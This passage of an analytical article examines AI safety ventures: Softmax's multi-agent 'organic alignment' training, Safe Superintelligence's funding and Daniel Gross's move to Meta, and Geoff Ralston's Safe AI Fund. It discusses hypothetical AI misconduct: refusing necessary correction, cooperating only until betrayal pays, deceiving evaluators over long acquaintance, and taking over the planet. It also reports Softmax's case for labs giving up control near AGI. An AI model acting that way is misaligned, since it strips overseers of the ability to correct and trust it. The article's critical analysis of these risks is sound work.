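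The example also works against Shear. Some soldiers who put their country first have refused to commit massacres, but others have staged coups. The same ability that lets an AI refuse a wicked order lets it refuse a necessary correction, which would be a loss of control. An AI can also refuse orders without its developers giving up control. Commercial chatbots already refuse to help with weapons, and their developers can still retrain them or shut them down. Shear would object that these refusals are only as good as the company rules they follow. Softmax calls such control a "deceptive trap" because it works best on weak AI and worst on strong AI, which is more likely to know better than the person or rule controlling it.

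Shear does want developers to keep steering AI tools that are less intelligent than people. He told McKenzie he would accept a law that capped the power of such tools and banned centralized control over them. Four months later he called a pause in AI development "totally unrealistic and silly". A cap might be almost as hard to achieve, because governments would have to stop companies from building their most profitable products.

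### What Softmax is doing

Softmax uses reinforcement learning to train many AI agents together in simple, game-like worlds. The agents have to cooperate and compete to earn points. Each agent's surroundings keep changing because the others are learning too, so it can't succeed by memorizing one strategy.

Shear compares the plan to the training of language models. Developers first train a model on an enormous range of text and later tune it for particular jobs. Softmax likewise wants to start by exposing agents to as many kinds of teams, rivalries and rule changes as possible. If small groups learn to align, each group should start to behave like a larger agent. Softmax would then train those larger agents together and repeat the process until the agents were capable enough to align with people.

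The company lists 23 people, including Shear and Bloomin. Bloomin spent two decades building infrastructure at Google, Facebook and Asana. The others include machine learning researchers, a game engine developer and Michael Smith, a co-founder of the Center for Applied Rationality. Goldstein has stepped back to a board role.

Softmax has also sponsored theoretical work by the neuroscientist Erik Hoel on measuring how much each level of a system, such as a cell, a person or a family, explains what the system does. Shear thinks these measurements could show whether an agent is part of a larger whole, but he said the method still needed too much computing power.

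Softmax's central claim is that the AI agents that stay loyal to people will be the same kind that stay loyal to one another. Shear has spoken of "really interesting progress", but neither he nor the company's account of its plan gives an experimental result that tests this claim. In a good test, researchers would train agents with one another, then place them with people whose interests differed from theirs, in a situation where the agents would gain from betrayal and nobody would punish it. The researchers could then compare them with agents trained in the usual way.

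In the near term, Shear hopes for an AI that cares about people the way a dog does, which he would consider an incredible achievement. He imagines a digital guard dog that watches a computer for scams. He doesn't know whether AI can ever reach a person's level of care.

### Would these agents care about people?

Agents can be devoted to one another and still be dangerous to everyone else. A tiger's cells cooperate very well, but the tiger still kills deer. Shear sees this problem. When he described how language let humans take over the planet, he said that any other animal had "better hope" to be in the group that humans like.

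Shear says an AI would first belong to a small group, and through it to a neighborhood, a city and humanity. It would recognize that people, too, are alive and want to thrive. People would have to care about the AI in return, because an AI treated as a slave would correctly conclude that it was not part of the group. But recognizing that another creature has feelings doesn't always lead to treating it as an equal. Shear said that people "sort of enslave horses" and that he saw no real issue with it. A much smarter AI might see no real issue with treating people the same way.

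The agents may also cooperate only because it earns points. Such an agent would look caring in training and stop cooperating when betrayal earned more. Evolution did produce cells that reliably work for the good of the body, but it took an immense number of generations, and countless animals died of cancer. McKenzie pointed out that many people at the conference where they were speaking expected powerful AI within three to 15 years. Shear said the problem was almost entirely engineering but gave no schedule for solving it.

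Lessons from simple worlds may not carry over to large models. Blackwell's team at OpenAI faced the same difficulty with robots trained in simulation, and simulated societies leave out far more than simulated physics does. Language models are a weak comparison here because they learned from text that people wrote. Agents trained in Softmax's game worlds may learn a lot about other agents but very little about humans.

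Shear doesn't expect every AI to turn out well. He imagines hundreds of millions or billions of them, with an AI police force to catch the bad ones. He thinks a healthy AI would see taking over the planet as a kind of cancer. This arrangement could contain isolated failures, but it would help much less if many AIs shared the same flaw, or if one attacker could do more damage than all the defenders could prevent.

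Krier rejected the premise that a very capable AI must be a being. He thinks that even superintelligence could remain a tool, and that a model that says it is hungry is not in the same position as a hungry person. Shear asked him repeatedly what evidence would change his mind, and Krier had no clear answer. He did point out that people could make a serious mistake either by mistreating a being or by giving moral standing to a machine that has no experiences.

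To judge whether an AI has pain, pleasure and thought, Shear would spend a long time with it and look inside it for layers of self-monitoring, in which the system tracks its own states, then tracks how those change, and so on. He is sure that current language models don't have all of these layers. But a being that has pain, pleasure and thought can still be cruel. To judge whether an AI cares about people, Shear relies mostly on long acquaintance, though a patient deceiver could go undetected.

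Organic alignment would make testing harder in another way. Developers usually freeze a model's main structure after training, but Shear's AI would have to keep learning because families and countries keep changing. Shear acknowledges that nobody knows how to keep a model learning indefinitely. It can suddenly lose what it knew or get stuck on one way of seeing things. Even if neither happened, the results of a safety test would apply only to the AI as it was when tested.

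By Shear's account, Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known writers on AI risk, accepts that an AI that truly cared about people would be safe but thinks Softmax has no chance of building one. Shear disagrees but admits that Yudkowsky "actually could be right". He agrees with Yudkowsky that trying to control a superhuman tool would end in everyone's death. In September 2025 Shear endorsed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book Yudkowsky wrote with Nate Soares, according to Doom Debates' *Ex-OpenAI CEO Says AI Labs Are Making a HUGE Mistake* (2025).

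The danger of giving up control of AI depends on when labs do it. Shear isn't asking anyone to do it now, and he told McKenzie that people don't need to treat Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, as a friend. But he wants labs to give up control as they approach AGI, and he hasn't said what proof they should have first that an AI cares.

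## How have Daniel Gross and Geoff Ralston tried to make AI safer through companies?

Daniel Gross co-founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI), a lab that planned to sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence. He left after a year to work on AI products at Meta. SSI has raised billions of dollars but has released no notable model or research paper. Geoff Ralston's Safe AI Fund makes small investments in startups that sell safety and security tools. His team has become less confident that these investments are helping, and he now seeks philanthropic money as well.

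### A lab with one product

Gross, Ilya Sutskever and Daniel Levy announced Safe Superintelligence (SSI) on June 19, 2024. Sutskever had left OpenAI the month before, and Levy had worked with him there. Gross had overseen machine learning at Apple, which bought his search startup, Cue, in 2013. He had since invested in many AI startups.

In its founding statement, Safe Superintelligence described itself as a "straight-shot" lab with "one goal and one product". Most labs sell access to each model and use the income to train a better one, but Safe Superintelligence planned to rely on investors' money until it had built a safe superintelligence. Without a launch date to meet, it would have less reason to cut its testing short. The founders thought this plan would spare a small team the distraction of product cycles and keep its safety work "insulated from short-term commercial pressures".

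SSI's founders planned to improve its AI's capabilities "as fast as possible while making sure our safety always remains ahead". But they did not explain how they would measure whether safety was ahead, or promise to stop if it fell behind. Outsiders can't check whether it is ahead, because SSI keeps its research secret. Altman sees one benefit of releasing models step by step as letting people find flaws by using them, but outsiders can't use SSI's models.

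### Investors in place of customers

SSI raised $1 billion in September 2024 at a valuation of $5 billion, and reportedly another $2 billion by March 2025, according to *Ilya获黄仁勋重金押注* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 智东西. By July 2025 the company was worth $32 billion, though it had no product or revenue. SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) put the total raised at more than $7 billion.

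In July 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia said it was investing in SSI too, reportedly $5 billion. The deal should increase SSI's computing power tenfold within a year. Nvidia had been allowed to see SSI's research and said the lab had reached significant milestones. That is useful evidence, since few outsiders have seen the work, but Nvidia has money at stake and sells the chips SSI will use. Nvidia also didn't say whether the milestones were related to safety.

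A lab without customers depends heavily on its investors, who may want a product. In August some of them were thought to be pressing Sutskever for progress toward a launch, according to Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026). One investor, Gavin Baker, said SSI would release its first language model within days, but the company does not appear to have done so. Selling a model before building superintelligence would mean giving up an important part of SSI's founding plan.

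The rumored model would update its own weights, the numbers that determine its answers, while reading a document. This is the kind of continual learning that Shear wants. Globes reported that some experts expected such learning to make the model safer, but also that SSI had not necessarily built a safer model.

### Gross leaves for Meta

Gross was SSI's chief executive for its first year, but there is little public information about what he did there. The technical team reported to Sutskever, so Gross probably ran the business side. He also had a financial interest in SSI through an investment by NFDG, the venture capital firm he founded with Nat Friedman, a former head of the software site GitHub.

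In 2025 Meta tried to buy SSI and hire Sutskever, who refused. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, then approached Gross, according to *Ilya Sutskever Named CEO of Superintelligence Startup After Meta Poaches Predecessor* (Jackson, 2025). Gross left in June. On July 3 Sutskever took over as chief executive and told staff and investors that Gross's work at SSI had been "winding down". Sources told Hu, a Reuters reporter, that Gross would lead Meta's AI products division. Meta also hired Friedman and was reportedly buying a stake in NFDG.

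Gross left SSI, which had sworn off products, for a job running products at Meta. He may have changed his mind about SSI's plan, wanted to work with Friedman, or simply liked Meta's offer. He did not respond to Reuters' request for comment.

Gross's job had changed by January 2026, when Zuckerberg announced Meta Compute, a program to build data centers for Meta's pursuit of superintelligence. Zuckerberg planned tens of gigawatts of capacity this decade and hundreds or more over time, according to Axios' *Meta launches new "Meta Compute" initiative to build AI infrastructure* (2026). One gigawatt could power hundreds of thousands of homes. Santosh Janardhan, a longtime Meta executive, builds and runs the data centers, while Gross leads long-term planning. Gross's group forecasts how much computing power Meta will need years from now, chooses sites, and secures scarce chips and energy, according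 to Goldman's *Meta宣布全力加码这一高成本新赛道* (2026), an article in Fortune's Chinese edition. Mann reported in *How Meta Is Reshaping Its Organization for an AI Computing Blitz* that Gross and Janardhan report directly to Zuckerberg.

This work affects AI risk mainly by helping Meta train more capable models. Safety researchers also need computing power, but the duties Zuckerberg listed for Gross's group do not include safety. Briefly's *Mark Zuckerberg announces new 'Meta Compute' initiative* quotes his list: "long-term capacity strategy, supplier partnerships, industry analysis, planning, and business modeling".

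Gross's views on AI risk are hard to establish. The main evidence is SSI's founding statement, which Fortune (2024) attributed to all three founders. In it, they claimed that superintelligence was within reach and that building a safe one was "the most important technical problem of our time", but they did not describe what might go wrong or how likely it was. Sutskever has since said that SSI's model will focus on safety, reliability and humanity, but Gross had already left by then. In a farewell post, which Calcalist's *I expect miracles* quoted, Gross said he was honored "to have been able to assist in getting SSI off the ground". He praised the team and predicted a bright future for the company, but did not mention safety.

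### Ralston's case for selling safety

When Ralston left YC at the end of 2022, people wanted him to talk about startups, but he "would always just talk about AI," he told Pillay (2026) in TIME's *Geoff Ralston*. In 2025 he started the Safe AI Fund with his own money. He jokingly suggested that he took a startup approach because he had spent 12 years at YC.

In his launch essay, *Accelerating Safely*, Ralston took rapid progress in AI as given and asked whether it could be safe. He thought AI might do "devastating, even ultimate harm" and that both optimists and pessimists accepted this possibility. He was bothered that "safe" had become a loaded word in arguments about AI.

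Ralston explained the business case in *How profits can drive AI safety*, an opinion article for Transformer. He argued that people and companies will hold back from using AI they can't trust, so companies can make money from tools that make it trustworthy. In his view, investors will back those tools for the returns, and safety will spread even if investors care about nothing else. He compared this to cybersecurity, a $300 billion industry that helps the internet economy grow. He also pointed to air travel, where some five billion passengers a year board planes without a second thought because decades of work have made flying safe.

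A market for safety needs customers who know what they are paying to prevent, and cybersecurity has them because cyberattacks happen constantly. It also needs oversight and a chance to learn from failures. Flying became safe partly because governments certify aircraft and investigate crashes, and because the industry survived those crashes and learned from them. Nobody could learn that way from an AI disaster that killed everyone.

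In the same article, Ralston wrote that purely profit-driven approaches were unlikely to solve misaligned AI, permanent authoritarian rule through surveillance, or the breakdown of a shared reality. He wanted public investment, international cooperation and sustained alignment research for those problems. But he also insisted that safety companies must be able to become profitable, because philanthropy and regulation alone could not spread safety widely enough.

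### What the fund offers and what it backs

The fund first invests $100,000 through a SAFE, the contract YC devised, with a valuation cap of $10 million. The cap is the highest valuation at which the money can turn into shares. If a startup's next investors value it at $20 million, the fund's money still converts as if the company were worth $10 million, so the fund gets 1% of the company instead of 0.5%. If the new investors then take 20% of the company, the fund's share shrinks to 0.8%. If they value the startup at only $5 million, the cap doesn't matter and the fund gets about 2% before they buy in.

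These terms are generous to founders. YC takes 7% of a company for its first $125,000, which is equivalent to 5.6% for $100,000. Ralston also holds weekly office hours with each startup, coaches founders on applying to YC and introduces them to investors. In *Former YC President, Geoff Ralston, Launches Fund for "Safe AI" Startups*, McKay described the fund as a step toward an accelerator. Ralston would not disclose the fund's size or backers.

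Ralston defines AI safety broadly. His wish list included tools for aligning models and for working out what happens inside them (interpretability). He also wanted better information security, warning systems for new pathogens, ways to spot disinformation, superhuman forecasting and software for negotiating treaties. He said he would not back fully autonomous weapons, according to Briefly's *Former Y Combinator president Geoff Ralston launches new AI 'safety' fund*. This breadth makes it easier to find companies with paying customers, but some of them may do little about the dangers that worry him most.

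Three of the companies he has backed sell quite different things:

- Lucid Computing uses cryptography to prove where in the world an AI model is running. This could reassure a customer whose data must stay in one country. Governments might also use such proofs to enforce an agreement on AI.
- The AI Underwriting Company develops insurance standards for AI agents. An insurer that has to pay when an agent fails has good reason to demand tests first.
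- Chimera Cybersecurity uses AI to defend small businesses against attacks as they happen. This is useful, but it has the weakest connection to loss of control.

### The turn to catastrophic risks

By August 2026 the fund had invested in nearly 30 companies. At $100,000 each, the first checks would come to just under $3 million, far less than SSI has raised. Pillay reported that Ralston's team had become "a little less optimistic" that it was making a difference, and that the fund had begun to focus more on catastrophic risks. The team's doubts are somewhat credible because a fund has little reason to exaggerate them, but Ralston gave no figures to explain them.

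In 2026 he also launched a nonprofit to help develop the Bio Action Plan, which calls for $2.5 billion in philanthropic investment to defend against pathogens and pandemics. AI is making biological engineering easier, which may let more people create something dangerous.

Ralston had already listed early warning of pathogens among the things he wanted startups to build, and the fund has invested in companies working on biological threats. The new plan suggests that he no longer expects startups to provide enough of this defense. That would make economic sense, because a system that detects an outbreak early protects everyone, even people who don't pay for it, so a company would struggle to charge for most of the benefit.

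He is more pessimistic about AI than his sales pitch suggests. He believes that today's systems have minds people only partly understand and that future ones may escape human control. In Metacast's June 2025 podcast *Stop What Could Go Wrong and Build a Safer AI Future*, he described AI as a set of entities that would reshape how people live, and distinguished intelligent agents from tools. He told TIME that nearly all the frontier labs were being "incredibly irresponsible", though he thought some of them meant well.

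If he is right that the people running the labs don't take enough care, his business model has a problem, because the companies that most need safety tools may not buy enough of them. His startups can sell to banks and small businesses, but those customers have little influence over how a frontier lab trains its next model.

Ralston compares the future of AI to a tightrope over a precipice and says people will have to use whatever leverage they have. He says he has been more willing to spend his money than to become a public figure, and that this may be "a failing."

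### Will anyone pay to prevent a disaster?

Customers mostly pay to avoid losses that would fall on them. Suppose a tool would lower the chance of a $10 trillion disaster by one in 10,000, which makes it worth $1 billion to the world. If the disaster would also destroy a lab worth $500 billion, the lab's owners would lose at most that $500 billion, so the tool is worth only $50 million to them. A lab that looked only at its own finances would not buy the tool for $100 million, even though everyone else would want it to.

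Laws and insurance can narrow this gap by making labs pay for more of the harm they cause. Insurance works well for harms such as an agent deleting a customer's files, but badly for a catastrophe so large that no insurer could pay the claims. Laws that punish a lab afterward also work badly for such a catastrophe. Rules that require precautions in advance would do more, because they would give safety startups customers even where the lab had little to gain. This is consistent with Ralston's view that markets need help with the worst risks.

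A better reply is that everyday products can also help with rare disasters. Security that keeps competitors from stealing a model may also keep terrorists from getting it. A method for finding out why a chatbot gives bad financial advice might later help researchers detect a model that deceives them. But startups improve what their customers ask for, and a bank testing its chatbot won't necessarily ask for a way to detect long-term deception by a model.

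AI safety companies seem to have some buyers. Gold (2026) reports in *Meta parts ways with Virtue AI* that Virtue AI, a safety and security startup, worked with OpenAI, Anthropic and the US government's standards agency. SSI has raised billions, which shows that investors will fund a lab with safety in its name. Neither fact shows how much risk has fallen, and SSI's investors may be paying mainly for Sutskever's ability to build powerful AI.

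### Safety that speeds things up

A company that makes AI safer may also make dangerous AI arrive sooner. Ralston says people will adopt AI faster if they trust it, and he presents this as a benefit. SSI wants to improve capabilities and safety together. A tool that helps engineers find a model's mistakes can also help them make the next model more capable, and investment in a safety lab can buy chips for training.

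Whether this trade is good depends on how much safer a tool makes each model and how many more models labs build because of it. If a tool halves the danger of each new model but lets labs build three times as many, the total danger rises by half. If labs would have built nearly as many without it, the tool is a clear improvement. In his launch essay, Ralston assumes something close to this, since he thought the decision to accelerate had already been made. The assumption is more reasonable for a small startup selling tests than for SSI, which is trying to build superintelligence and may give its rivals another reason to hurry.

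### When a bigger company hires the founders

A safety company can also lose the people who made it worth funding. Meta failed to buy SSI but hired its chief executive. In June 2026, Meta hired staff from Virtue AI, then let them go four months later. Gold reported that a Meta spokesperson blamed clashing work styles and said the company remained focused on safety and alignment. Virtue AI had been able to serve several labs at once, which its staff could hardly do as Meta employees.

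Such moves can sometimes help safety. A researcher inside a large lab can influence models that an outside supplier never sees, and the hope of a sale or a well-paid job may persuade talented people to start safety companies. But the new employer decides what its recruits work on, and Meta put Gross in charge of planning for more computing power.

SSI could keep going after Gross left because Sutskever, who led its research, stayed and kept the company independent. A startup with two founders and $100,000 from Ralston would have a much harder time continuing if one founder left.
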